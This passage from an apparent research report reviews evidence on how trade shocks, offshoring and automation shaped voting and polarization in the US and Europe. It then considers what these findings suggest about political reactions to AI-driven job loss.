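- **A move to the right.** The machinist comes to prefer conservative candidates, and would have done so even under a Republican president.
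- **Polarization.** The machinist moves away from the center, and a neighbor may react to the same loss by moving toward the opposite end.
- **A demand for protection or compensation.** The machinist wants tariffs or financial help and votes for whoever promises them.

The 2016 vote alone can't tell these apart, because Trump was a challenger, a Republican, a critic of his party's moderates and a supporter of tariffs. Researchers need data for which the explanations predict different results:

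| Response | Data that would identify it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-incumbent voting | Elections held under presidents of each party | The party in office loses votes, whichever it is |
| Move to the right | The same elections | The right gains, whoever is in office |
| Polarization | The ideology of donors and winners, as well as their party | Moderates lose to politicians nearer either end |
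| Protection or compensation | Party positions on trade, and records of who received aid | The more protectionist party gains, and aid weakens the reaction |

### Votes against the party in office

American workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition can apply to the Department of Labor for compensation. The political scientist Yotam Margalit used these applications to find where people had lost jobs to trade. *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a press summary of the research, reports that he examined all 22,287 applications from 1996 to 2004, covering 2.1 million workers, and compared them with votes in 3,111 counties.

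Margalit estimated that George W. Bush lost about 180,000 votes in 2004 because of these job losses, or one vote for every 7.1 jobs. Because about half the electorate had already opposed Bush in 2000 and had no support to withdraw, Margalit put the real rate closer to one vote for every 3.5 jobs. He found a similar loss for the incumbent party in the 2000 election, when the Democrat Bill Clinton was president. Anti-incumbent voting explains both results, while a move to the right would not explain why Bush lost votes.

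The national effect was small, about 0.15 percent of the 122 million votes cast in 2004. But in the affected counties, Bush lost between 0.2 and 4 percentage points of support, which could decide a close race.

The penalty was smaller where the government had approved the workers' applications. Workers who showed that trade had contributed to their job losses could get income support, help with the cost of retraining and tax credits for health care. Margalit also found that voters punished presidents much more for jobs lost to foreign competitors than for jobs lost to American ones. Without the aid, we would expect a larger penalty where applications succeeded. The smaller one is decent evidence that the aid reduced it. But the government did not approve applications at random, and successful applicants may have had other advantages, such as an effective union.

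Baccini and Weymouth (2021), in *Gone For Good*, found more mixed evidence of anti-incumbent voting. They studied manufacturing layoffs from all causes, including automation, in three presidential elections. Layoffs reduced the Democratic vote in 2012 and 2016, when Obama was president, though the effect in 2012 was less than half as large as in 2016. If voters punish the incumbent party for layoffs, the Republicans should have lost votes in 2008, when Bush was president. An analysis that pools the three elections suggests they did, but the 2008 results on their own show no significant effect.

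Baccini and Weymouth conclude that layoffs harm Democratic incumbents more than Republican ones. They may be right, but their data include only one election with a Republican in office, and it took place during a financial crisis that gave voters everywhere a reason to punish his party.

### Voters and the parties' positions on trade

Before the 1990s, the Democratic Party was more protectionist than the Republican Party. Clinton broke with much of his party by supporting the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994 and soon removed most tariffs on Mexican goods. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2022) ranked counties by how much tariffs had protected their industries from Mexican competition in 1990, then compared the most protected quarter of counties with the least protected quarter.

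The most protected counties, many of them in the upper South, had been the most Democratic of the four groups. They began to trend Republican in the mid-1990s, and by the early 2000s were at least as Republican as any other group. Government benefits to these counties rose only slightly relative to their job losses.

White Southerners had been leaving the Democrats for decades, which could explain part of this, so Choi and colleagues also used a survey that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1994. Many people with protectionist views in 1992 had moved toward the Republicans by 1994, and the pattern held after adjusting for their opinions on other issues. The shift was larger among white people, especially men and people without degrees, and among social conservatives.

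Some voters seem to have stayed with the Democrats because of trade, despite disagreeing with them on social issues, and had less reason to stay once Clinton supported NAFTA. The larger shift toward Republicans among social conservatives fits this explanation. It is likelier than a demand for protection, which can't fully explain the shift because Republicans in Congress had also voted for NAFTA.

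Voters' reactions may also have depended on whether they could move away. Flaherty (2022), in *Geographic Mobility and Globalization Backlash*, argues that in regions hit by NAFTA, people who were unlikely to move supported anti-trade populism, while those who could move to thriving cities favored open trade. He used census records to estimate each person's chance of moving, then applied these estimates to voters surveyed in both 1992 and 1996, the years the businessman Ross Perot ran for president.

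The China shock at first had the opposite effect on the parties. Until 2000, the United States renewed its low tariffs on Chinese goods one year at a time. If a renewal had failed, the average tariff would have risen from about 4 percent to about 34 percent. Congress made the low rates permanent in October 2000, which removed a risk for firms that wanted to import from China. In *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, Che, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured each county's exposure by how much the tariffs protecting its industries would have risen if a renewal had failed.

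From the 1990s to the early 2000s, the Democratic share of the vote rose by 2.4 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. This gain began to fade in 2010 and had disappeared by 2014. The effect was clearest in House elections, weaker in Senate elections, and not significant in presidential elections.

Che and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to how the parties voted on trade in Congress. They compared Democrats and Republicans who had barely won their House seats, since such winners tend to represent similar districts. The two groups voted alike on trade bills in the 1990s, but in the early 2000s the Democrats were more likely to vote for restrictions. The difference disappeared after 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement in the Republican Party, brought in members more hostile to trade deals.

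This fits the view that voters wanted protection from imports, but it fits voters turning against the president's party almost equally well, because the Democrats gained under a Republican president and the gain faded under a Democratic one. Feigenbaum and Hall provide better evidence that voters wanted protection. They found that House members from districts exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to support protectionist bills. The increase was the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive seats, where members had the most reason to worry about voters.

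### More Republican seats without more Republican votes

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied who won House seats between 2002 and 2016 and how far the winners were from the political center. It measured ideology by campaign donations. A donor who gives to the same candidates as the National Rifle Association, for example, counts as conservative, and a candidate's score is the average of their donors' scores. Candidates count as moderate if their score would have put them in the more centrist half of their party's House members in 2002.

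The table compares a district at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th:

| Change from 2002 to 2010 | Effect of greater exposure |
|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters | +2.6 points |
| Donations from liberal donors | +35% |
| Donations from moderate donors | +12% (not significant) |
| Donations from conservative donors | +23% (weakly significant) |
| Republican share of the vote | −0.5 points (not significant) |
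| Chance that a Republican wins | +12 points |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins | +15 points (weakly significant) |
| Chance that a moderate Democrat wins | −8 points (not significant) |

The Republicans became much more likely to win seats in exposed districts, although their share of the vote did not rise. This can happen if a party gains votes in close races and loses them where the result is not in doubt. Suppose there are three districts of equal size:

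| District | Republican vote in 2002 | Republican vote in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Democratic | 30% | 29% |
| Competitive | 48% | 52% |
| Safe Republican | 70% | 62% |
| **Average** | **49.3%** | **47.7%** |
| **Republican seats** | **1** | **2** |

Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated safe districts from competitive ones, though none of those estimates is statistically significant. Exposure to import competition also made narrow Republican victories more common and victories by more than 20 points less common.

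The Republican gains in seats first appeared in the 2010 election and lasted through 2016. The later results are less certain because 425 of the 432 mainland districts changed their boundaries before the 2012 election. Autor and colleagues therefore left out the change between 2010 and 2012 in redrawn districts.

Places more exposed to import competition partly moved to the right and partly polarized. Donations grew most at the two ends of the political spectrum, while seats went mainly to conservative Republicans, at the expense of moderate Democrats. Television viewing moved only to the right. Between 2004 and 2012, Fox News's share of the cable news audience rose about 5 percentage points more in the more exposed places, although people there did not watch more cable news overall. Autor and colleagues call their evidence of an ideological realignment "strong though not definitive", which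 seems fair because many of the estimates are only weakly significant.

### Race, status and income

The clearest evidence of polarization comes from comparing areas by racial makeup. Exposure to Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans where most adults were non-Hispanic white and liberal Democrats where most were not. In areas without a white majority, the more exposed places were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have a liberal Democrat in the House by 2016 and 21.1 points less likely to have a moderate one. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of area, but Republicans gained overall because about 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities.

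Voters therefore moved in opposite directions after the same kind of shock, which a general drift to the right cannot explain. However, the result for minority areas rests on the equivalent of only about 62 districts, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false finding.

The study discusses several possible reasons for voters' response. Import competition reduces local tax revenue and leads more people to claim benefits, so groups may compete for public money and support different politicians to defend their share. Hardship may also make people identify more strongly with their own group, and politicians may encourage this to win votes. The study can't determine how much each reason contributed.

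Baccini and Weymouth looked more closely at status, using Census Bureau records that count manufacturing layoffs by county and by workers' race. Because a county's layoffs might be related to its politics in other ways, Baccini and Weymouth predicted each county's layoffs from layoffs in the rest of the country and the county's earlier share of manufacturing jobs.

In 2016, the Democrats lost more votes in counties where more white workers had lost factory jobs. Factory layoffs among non-white workers showed no such pattern, and layoffs in services had no significant effect. Baccini and Weymouth calculate that the Democratic share of the national vote would have been 3.6 percent higher if every county had had as few layoffs of white manufacturing workers as a county at the 25th percentile. This figure is rough because it uses differences between counties to estimate a national total.

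In a survey of up to 63,605 people, white voters in counties with more layoffs were less likely to vote for Hillary Clinton relative to non-white voters in the same county. The difference was mainly between white and Black voters, with no clear difference between white voters and Hispanic or Asian voters. Layoffs also reduced turnout among people of color relative to white people.

Lost income alone does not explain this difference. Workers of color lost more manufacturing jobs than their share of employment would predict, yet they did not turn to Trump. In another survey, white people in hard-hit districts were more likely than others there to say the economy was getting worse, the country was on the wrong track and there was less opportunity to get ahead, but they were no more likely to say their own finances had worsened.

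Baccini and Weymouth interpret this as a sign that some white voters saw factory closures as a threat to their group's status. The survey answers are consistent with that, but none of the four questions is about status or race. Someone who says the country is on the wrong track may only be worried about their town. Party loyalty could also explain the racial difference, because no Republican presidential candidate since 1968 had won more than 13 percent of the Black vote. The results are good evidence that voters were reacting to more than their own income, but weaker evidence that concern about their group's status was the reason.

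The arrival of immigrants and other new workers in places exposed to import competition may also have affected votes. In a 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues report that the share of US-born white men without degrees fell by 8 percentage points among workers aged 40 to 64. They suggest that some older workers may have become more receptive to right-wing populism because they saw these changes while their own prospects declined. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

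### Why the American results differ

The main studies cover different elections and measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | Party of the president | Who gained in exposed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Votes for president and the House, 1990s and 2000s | Democrat, then Republican | Republicans |
| Margalit | Votes for president, 2000 and 2004 | Democrat, then Republican | Republicans, then Democrats |
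| Che and colleagues | House votes, compared with the 1990s | Republican, then Democrat from 2009 | Democrats, until the gain faded after 2010 |
| Autor and colleagues | House seats, 2002 to 2016 | Republican, then Democrat from 2009 | Republicans, from 2010 |
| Baccini and Weymouth | Votes for president, 2008, 2012 and 2016 | Republican, then Democrat | Unclear in 2008, then Republicans |

Anti-incumbent voting explains more of this table than any other response, because the president's party usually lost ground. It doesn't explain why the NAFTA counties remained Republican under Bush. Choi and colleagues think voters reacted differently to NAFTA because it was so prominent. Perot made opposition to it central to his 1992 campaign and won 19 percent of the vote, and the evening news covered it far more than the later change in China's tariff status. Voters who changed party over such a well-known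 issue may have been slower to change back.

A study's starting date also affects its findings. Che and colleagues point out that about two-thirds of the fall in manufacturing employment between 2000 and 2007 happened between the elections of November 2000 and November 2002. A study that begins in 2002 misses how voters first reacted. If people in exposed places had already moved toward the Democrats by then, some of the later Republican gains were a return to how they had voted in the 1990s. That weakens the claim that Chinese imports made these places permanently more Republican. It weakens the evidence of polarization less, since a party's vote can return to its old level while its politicians become more extreme.

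The results for presidential elections still conflict. Autor and colleagues found that greater exposure to import competition raised the Republican share of the vote by about 0.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and by about 1 point between 2000 and 2016. Anti-incumbent voting would have lowered the Republican share in 2008, when the president was a Republican. Che and colleagues found no significant effect. They used all presidential elections, whereas Autor and colleagues used only those in which no sitting president was running. Both estimates by Autor and colleagues are only weakly significant, so the true effect may be close to zero.

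Even a small effect can matter in a close election. Autor and colleagues calculated in 2017 that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. The calculation assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed, including the candidates.

### Western Europe and voters who kept their jobs

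European voters have more parties to choose from, so their policy preferences are easier to see. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 national elections in fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They scored party manifestos for nationalism and for general left-right position, and measured each region's exposure to Chinese imports much as economists had measured it for American commuting zones. They compared only districts voting in the same election, so a national scandal or recession could not produce the result.

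Where imports had grown faster, people voted for parties that were more nationalist and more right-wing. In a region at the 75th percentile of exposure, imports grew by about €50 more per worker over two years than in a region at the 25th. That difference raised the vote share of radical right parties, such as France's National Front, by about 0.7 percentage points. These parties averaged 5 percent of the vote, so the effect was small but not negligible. The median voter's choice also moved to the right.

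Colantone and Stanig argue that people who lost from trade once voted for left-wing parties that promised more generous benefits, under an informal bargain in which governments opened their markets and compensated the losers. As companies became able to move to countries with lower taxes, these promises became harder to keep, and voters turned to parties that offered trade protection instead. Radical right parties often combined this with lower taxes and appeals to national identity.

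The voting results are consistent with this account but don't show that voters had stopped believing in compensation. Colantone and Stanig also cite Swank and Betz's study of 83 European elections, which found that openness to trade was less closely tied to radical right success in countries with more universal welfare states. Like Margalit's result, this suggests that compensation can reduce voters' reaction.

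Colantone and Stanig also used a survey of about 60,000 voters to check which groups responded to import competition. Service workers and public sector workers became more likely to vote for the radical right in exposed regions, even though Chinese imports did not directly threaten their jobs. Their shift was not detectably different from that of other voters. On the general left-right scale, public sector workers moved less than others and unemployed people moved more, but both groups moved to the right.

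The political response extended beyond people who had lost their jobs. Political scientists call it sociotropic voting when people vote based on the condition of their community or country instead of their own finances. But a waiter in a declining factory town may also be voting out of self-interest, since the decline can lower the waiter's pay. In either case, a count of displaced workers will underestimate how many voters react.

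This also makes the results for whole places hard to interpret. If the Republican vote share in a county rises by 2 points after a factory closes, the former factory workers or their neighbors may have switched parties, or some Democrats may have stayed home. Bisbee, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Small Dollar Donations and Globalization*, tried to avoid this problem by following individual donors before and after Boeing cut 5,275 jobs at its Seattle-area plant in 2017. Donations to ActBlue, which collects money for Democrats and liberal causes, rose less than half as much among donors near the plant as among those farther away. Donors in declining occupations gave less than before.

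Bisbee and colleagues conclude that layoffs mainly benefit conservatives, but their Boeing results cover only donations to the Democratic side. Those donations grew more slowly near the plant, which does not show that conservatives received more. Autor and colleagues, by contrast, found that liberal donations grew faster in exposed districts. One plant near a prosperous city is too little evidence to settle the question.

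### Conditions for polarization

Losing jobs to imports did not automatically polarize voters. In the early 2000s, places exposed to import competition mostly turned against a Republican president, and politicians far from the center made their clearest gains later. The conditions below were present when trade losses led to polarization. The first four affect whether people change their votes at all, and the last three affect whether politicians far from the center benefit. No study has tested them together, so it is unclear whether polarization requires all of them.

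| Condition | Evidence from trade | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are large enough locally to affect people who keep their jobs | Service and public sector workers in exposed European regions also moved to the right | Good |
| Voters can blame someone, especially a foreign competitor | Margalit found a larger penalty for jobs lost to foreign competition than to domestic competition | Moderate |
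| Aid is small compared with the losses | Approved compensation reduced the penalty for presidents, and benefits in the NAFTA counties replaced little of what people lost | Moderate |
| People can't easily move away | Flaherty links support for anti-trade populism to low mobility | Limited |
| A politician or party makes the losses an issue and offers a remedy | Perot campaigned against NAFTA, and radical right parties in Europe offered protection | Moderate, mostly from comparing cases |
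| Different groups blame different things or trust different politicians | Exposure helped conservative Republicans in white areas and liberal Democrats in minority areas | Moderate, with few minority districts |
| Many affected voters live where moderates hold competitive seats | Republicans appear to have gained votes in competitive districts, and moderate Democrats lost the most seats | Limited |

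## Political responses to offshoring

Voters' reactions to offshoring may be a better guide to the politics of AI than their reactions to import competition, because offshoring, like AI, displaces particular tasks rather than threatening everyone at a factory. Offshoring also affects a larger number of well-educated office workers than import competition does.

Offshoring divided workers whose jobs could move abroad. Those with more education or less routine work tended to favor open markets, even more than similar workers whose jobs could not move. Those with less education or more routine work were more likely to want protection or a generous welfare state. But most of this evidence dates from a time when educated workers had more to gain than to lose.

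### Education and party choice in Western Europe

In *The Electoral Consequences of Offshoring*, Rommel and Walter (2016) argue that an offshorable job is a risk for some and an opportunity for others. A firm that moves its assembly line abroad needs fewer assemblers at home but may need more people in research, marketing and distribution. Engineers and consultants can also sell their work to foreign clients, and some companies from poorer countries have opened research centers in rich ones to hire them. Rommel and Walter cite earlier findings that offshoring raised the wages of highly skilled workers and made them feel more secure in their jobs.

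They use this to predict how people will vote. An assembly worker whose job could move abroad should want generous benefits and therefore lean left. A consultant pays for those benefits through taxes but rarely needs them, so should prefer parties that favor free markets. Cleaners and doctors, whose jobs can't move abroad, should differ less in how they vote than assembly workers and consultants do.

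Rommel and Walter tested this on about 53,000 people in 18 countries, using five waves of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2010. They used Blinder's loosest definition, which counts a job as offshorable if he scored it above 25. Stricter cutoffs gave similar results. The table compares people with 8 years of education and people with 20. A positive number means the less educated were more likely to vote for that kind of party.

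| Party family | Gap in jobs that must stay (percentage points) | Gap in offshorable jobs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +7.8 | +14.4 |
| Liberal (free-market) | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Center-right | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| Populist right | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Green | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The gap between more and less educated people in voting for the left was almost twice as large among those with offshorable jobs. The estimates imply that an offshorable job lowered the chance of voting left by about 5 percentage points for someone with 20 years of education, but raised it by only 1 or 2 points for someone with 8. The education gap in voting for center-right parties was three times as large among people with offshorable jobs. The difference in the gap for liberal parties was not statistically significant, and the result for those parties weakened when Rommel and Walter adjusted for union membership.

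Having an offshorable job had no detectable effect on voting for the populist right. Rommel and Walter suggest that these parties appeal to low-skilled workers of all kinds, because those whose jobs can't move abroad may fear competition from immigrants instead. Colantone and Stanig found that Chinese imports increased support for the radical right among nearly everyone in the exposed regions. Comparing people with offshorable jobs to their neighbors would miss this shared shift.

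A harder problem is that people's political views may influence which jobs they choose. Someone who likes free markets may become a consultant rather than a teacher. When Rommel and Walter adjusted for where people placed themselves on the left-right scale, the effect of education on center-right and liberal voting no longer differed significantly between offshorable and other jobs. That adjustment may remove too much, since a job can also shape a person's ideology. The survey interviewed different people in each wave, so it can't show whether anyone changed their vote after taking an offshorable job.

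### Routine work and support for protection

In *Occupation and the Political Economy of Trade* (2017), Owen and Johnston distinguish workers who gain from trade from those who lose by how routine their jobs are. Employers can write down the steps of a routine task and teach them to lower-paid workers abroad, so rich countries are at a disadvantage in this work. In their account, offshorability only determines how strongly foreign competition helps or hurts a worker.

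Two computing jobs illustrate this. A programmer writes and tests code, while a systems designer does research and advises on how to use new methods. The two jobs are about equally offshorable, but the programmer's is more routine and more likely to move abroad. The designer is more likely to gain work from abroad. A theory based only on education or industry would predict that both workers favor free trade.

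Owen and Johnston used surveys of 18,772 people in 22 rich countries in 2003 and 22,560 people in 20 countries in 2013. Respondents said how far they agreed that their country should limit imports to protect its economy, on a scale from 1 to 5. The measure of routineness compares the importance of three kinds of task in each occupation:

**routineness = ln(routine tasks) − ln(abstract tasks) − ln(manual tasks)**

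The average routineness score is about 0. Systems designers score −0.09, bookkeepers 0.43 and programmers 0.51. In 2003, a one-point increase in routineness raised support for limiting imports by 0.07 points among people whose jobs could not be offshored and by 0.27 points among people with offshorable jobs. For comparison, four more years of schooling lowered support by 0.22 points. The results for 2013 were similar.

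Owen and Johnston's estimates show only a mild protectionist reaction among programmers and bookkeepers, although their theory puts both among the clear losers from trade. Having an offshorable job was associated with 0.54 points less support for import limits in the least routine occupation and 0.38 points more in the most routine one. The estimates for 2003 imply that the effect changed direction at a routineness score of about 0.6, which is above the scores for both bookkeepers and programmers. These office workers were therefore about as protectionist as people whose work was equally routine but couldn't be offshored. Programmers were only about 0.16 points more protectionist than systems designers, the same as the effect of three fewer years of schooling.

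The wording of the survey question may partly explain this result, because it asked about foreign products. A bookkeeper who fears that her work will move to Manila has little reason to want a tariff on shoes. Owen and Johnston also examined whether people thought large international companies damage local businesses, and found much the same pattern.

Education and routineness are related but distinct, and both seem to matter. Rommel and Walter's results held after they adjusted for routineness, and Owen and Johnston's held after they adjusted for schooling.

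### Attitudes to immigration

People who feel threatened by foreign competition might also turn against immigrants. Kaihovaara and Im (2020), in *Jobs at risk?*, studied this among employed people in 16 Western European countries between 2002 and 2014. Respondents rated immigration's effect on the economy from 0 (bad) to 10 (good), and the average was 5.4.

People in the most routine occupations gave lower ratings than people in the least routine ones. The difference was 0.80 points among people whose jobs had to stay in the country and 1.69 points among people whose jobs could be offshored, after adjusting for education, income, political views and other factors.

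Routine workers with offshorable jobs did not differ significantly in their views on immigration from equally routine workers whose jobs couldn't move, although Kaihovaara and Im had expected them to be the most hostile. The larger gap came from people in nonroutine jobs that could move abroad, such as engineers, who had the most favorable views of any group. As with voting for the left in Rommel and Walter's study, offshorability divided people mainly by changing the views of those who stood to gain.

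The gap in attitudes toward immigration between routine and nonroutine workers widened with offshorability mainly among people aged 40 or under and people with more than 13 years of education. It widened much less clearly, if at all, when the question was about culture or about admitting people of a different ethnic group. Kaihovaara and Im take this as a sign that economic prospects explain the pattern. They may be right, but they acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people in offshorable jobs have more contact with immigrants. They also suspect that some routine workers blame immigration for harm caused by technology.

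### When a local plant moves abroad

These surveys cover people whose jobs could move abroad, most of whom kept them. *Incumbents Beware* (Rickard 2021) examines how voters responded when jobs were moved abroad. Spain lost many factories in the early 2000s, as lower-wage countries prepared to join the European Union. In 2004 the average worker earned $17,547 a year in Spain and $5,513 in Poland. Rickard recorded each case in which a manufacturer moved production abroad, and kept only those that at least two sources confirmed.

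She then compared Catalan municipalities where a plant had moved abroad with those where none had. Between the 2000 and 2004 elections, the governing conservative People's Party lost about 8.1 percentage points in the first group and 6.1 in the second. The difference of about 2 points is her estimate of the effect of offshoring. The estimate falls to 1.3 points when she adjusts for population, unemployment and economic growth, but data on these factors were available for only about a fifth of the municipalities.

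A typical move eliminated 375 jobs and lost the party 1.2 points. The moves also affected people who didn't work at the plants. When the appliance maker Braun moved production from a town near Barcelona to China, it cut 690 jobs, and its suppliers and other local businesses cut an estimated 1,500 more. The effects seem to have reached nearby towns too, since the estimates grew when Rickard excluded neighboring municipalities from the comparison.

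Spanish voters in areas affected by offshoring punished incumbents, with no sign of a general move to the left or right. The Socialists, who governed Spain before the 2011 election, lost more votes in provinces where firms had moved jobs abroad. A three-party coalition governed Catalonia before the 2006 regional election. Its largest party lost between 1.7 and 2.8 points more in affected municipalities, while a party that campaigned for independence had no detectable loss.

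Rickard also found that voters punished offshoring more than other job losses. Between 2008 and 2011, the loss of 523 jobs to offshoring lowered the Socialists' vote in a province by 1.6 points, while losses from other causes had no significant effect. All the workers in this comparison had received similar government aid, so differences in aid can't explain the result. But the estimate for other job losses is too imprecise to rule out an equal penalty. A 2018 survey of 1,000 Spaniards gives some further support. Twice as many people said they would turn against the government over a local business moving abroad as over one moving elsewhere in Spain, though about half chose none of the events listed.

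Rickard suggests four reasons why offshoring might provoke a stronger reaction, and they apply unevenly to AI:

- **Voters think the government could have prevented it.** Spain had paid carmakers to stay. Voters might likewise expect a government to restrict or tax AI, but there may be no single decision for it to reverse.
- **The workers have more trouble finding similar jobs.** Many of those in Spain were middle-aged with few qualifications. Graduates displaced by AI might do better, unless similar jobs are disappearing too.
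- **The jobs are gone for good, and suppliers lose business.** A worker can follow a plant to another part of the country, but not a task that software has taken over. Replacing office staff does less harm to local suppliers than closing a factory.
- **News reports name a foreign country.** Rickard could identify the destination from the news in 90 percent of her cases. A job lost to software has no destination.

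### Offshoring and votes in American counties

Rickard's cases were all in manufacturing, so they provide little evidence about places with many graduates. In *Offshoring and Voting Patterns in the US*, Mayda, Oldenski and Steingress (2026) studied offshoring and votes for president, the House and the Senate in American counties from 2000 to 2020. They measured offshoring by employment growth at the foreign branches of American multinationals, in industries where those branches typically carry out stages of the company's own production.

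Mayda and colleagues found that more offshoring raised the incumbent party's vote in counties with more college-educated workers. It lowered that vote in counties with more manufacturing workers and in those with more people in occupations that are easy to move abroad. Offshoring also affected employment differently depending on workers' skills and tasks, and they conclude that voters rewarded or punished the incumbent party accordingly. Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2017), in *Winners and Losers in International Trade*, had similarly found that incumbent parties gained votes in counties with many highly skilled workers in tradable goods and services and lost votes in counties with a lot of low-skilled manufacturing.

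As with other results for whole places, the graduates themselves may not be the people who changed their votes. Some counties, such as suburban ones with many accountants and programmers, have both many graduates and many jobs that are easy to move. Offshoring would push the incumbent's vote there in both directions. These counties are also among the most exposed to AI.

### Whether educated workers would react differently to AI

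The consultants, analysts and systems designers who had the most to gain from offshoring do skilled work that is not especially routine. Language models can now do much of it. If educated workers accepted offshoring because it mostly threatened other people or raised their own pay, they may turn against AI once they lose out themselves.

Rommel and Walter's results give this idea some support, because education alone did not make people favor free markets. More educated people voted for slightly more right-wing parties if their jobs were offshorable, but for slightly more left-wing parties if their jobs had to stay in the country. If AI only took away the advantage of an internationally competitive job, highly educated people in offshorable jobs might come to vote like doctors and teachers. By the estimates above, that would raise their support for the left by about 5 points. The shift could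 be larger if they began to fear for their jobs.

The American reaction to offshoring in 2004, when the news was full of white-collar jobs moving to India, is a rough precedent for the politics of AI job loss. In a January poll by the University of Maryland's Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), 28 percent of people earning more than $100,000 a year wanted to actively promote trade, down from 57 percent in 1999, according to IndustryWeek's *U.S. Support For Free Trade Wanes* (2005). Support fell in most income groups but fastest among high earners, who had been the strongest supporters, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Read the numbers and weep* (2004). In another poll that May, 69 percent of Americans said outsourcing hurt the economy, CBS News reported.

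The timing suggests that educated people can change their minds about trade without losing their jobs. Liu and Trefler later found that imports of services had lowered average white-collar earnings by only about 1 percent over ten years. Most high earners who lost enthusiasm for trade were probably reacting to harm they feared but never suffered.

The size of this drop is uncertain, however, because a national poll includes few people with such high incomes. People who stopped wanting to promote trade had also not necessarily begun to oppose it. PIPA's *Majority of Americans Disapproves of US Government Approach to Trade* (2004) reports that 53 percent of all respondents in the same poll supported the growth of trade in principle but were dissatisfied with how the government was handling it. In Owen and Johnston's data for 2003, people with nonroutine offshorable jobs were still less protectionist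 than others, although the data cover many countries besides the United States.

There are also reasons to expect less of a reversal. If people with market-friendly views choose to become consultants, many will keep those views after AI takes some of their work. Among people with similar jobs, those with more education also tend to be more supportive of trade and immigration. Owen and Johnston note that this may have little to do with income, and Kaihovaara and Im think that education partly reflects tolerance. Graduates who lose work to AI may therefore demand better unemployment benefits or limits on AI without becoming hostile to immigrants. Consistent with this, Rommel and Walter found that offshorability affected votes for parties that differ on economic policy but not votes for the populist right. However, their data end in 2010, before populist right parties had grown to their present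 size.

Educated workers as a group may also not be losing from AI yet. *AI labor politics* argues that AI has so far increased demand for highly educated workers, partly because firms that adopt it need people with complementary skills. The study of GitHub Copilot suggests a division by age, with firms hiring fewer junior programmers but keeping their experienced staff. A senior engineer whose work becomes more valuable has reason to welcome AI, as the consultant had reason to welcome offshoring, but a recent graduate who can't find a first job does not. Surveys that measure AI exposure only by occupation would group the engineer and the graduate together, and their opposite reactions could cancel out.

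## Political responses to AI job loss so far

Workers who lose their jobs to imports can blame a foreign country or the politicians who signed the trade deal. Workers threatened by automation have no foreign culprit to blame, but they have often turned against trade and immigration. The reaction to AI may be different because its best-known makers are American companies. So far, the clearest political reaction to AI in the United States has been against data centers. Opponents complain about electricity bills and water at least as much as jobs.

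### Blaming trade for automation

The 2016 American National Election Studies survey included questions about people's work and their views on trade, immigration and offshoring. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had estimated how likely computers were to take over each occupation, and about 2,650 workers in the survey described their jobs clearly enough to be matched with these estimates. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration. The pattern remained after adjusting for education, income, party, nationalism and import competition in the worker's industry.

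The offshorability of a worker's job, measured on Blinder and Krueger's five-point scale, predicted neither opinion. It also didn't change how strongly automation risk predicted them. In Western Europe, by contrast, routine and nonroutine workers disagreed more if their jobs could move abroad. Automation risk was not significantly related to views on offshoring itself, perhaps because those views hardly varied. About 70 percent of people wanted the government to discourage companies from hiring abroad, and only 4 percent wanted it to encourage them.

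These results suggest misattribution, or blaming a job loss or threat on the wrong cause. But computers and imports can threaten the same worker, who may then have good reason to oppose trade. A better test includes only people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little foreign competition. Among them, too, those at higher risk of automation were more hostile to trade and immigration.

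Misattribution is a good explanation for this, but not the only one. A restaurant server in a factory town can lose income when imports close the factory, and the analysis included no measure of local import competition. A single survey also can't show whether fear of automation came before hostility to trade.

In 2016, only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the most important problem facing the country mentioned automation or technology. In a Pew survey the same year, two-thirds of Americans expected that within fifty years machines would do much of the work people do, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. Politicians had little reason to raise the subject, because a candidate could promise a tariff or a border wall, but a promise to keep computers out of offices would have sounded absurd.

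### Whom people can blame for AI

Some of the bookkeepers and programmers AI displaces may follow the same pattern and demand tariffs and limits on immigration, especially if their employers are also hiring abroad. But people are now far more aware of the technology. In a national AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

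Politicians have also blamed domestic companies. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, reports that Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for the House in a Pennsylvania district, said in an ad that big companies had come before and "left us with their mess to clean up". Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, directly compared the NAFTA trade agreement to AI preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from regulating AI.

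President Trump argues against slowing AI down on the grounds that China might get ahead, whereas candidates who wanted tariffs cited China as the reason to restrict imports. His argument has limited appeal, at least in the AP-NORC poll, where slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China highly important.

People may also begin to blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about 20 percent of all cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. An employer that overhired or lost customers may prefer to say it is modernizing. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labor in the film and television industries, told Cameron that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts executives wanted anyway.

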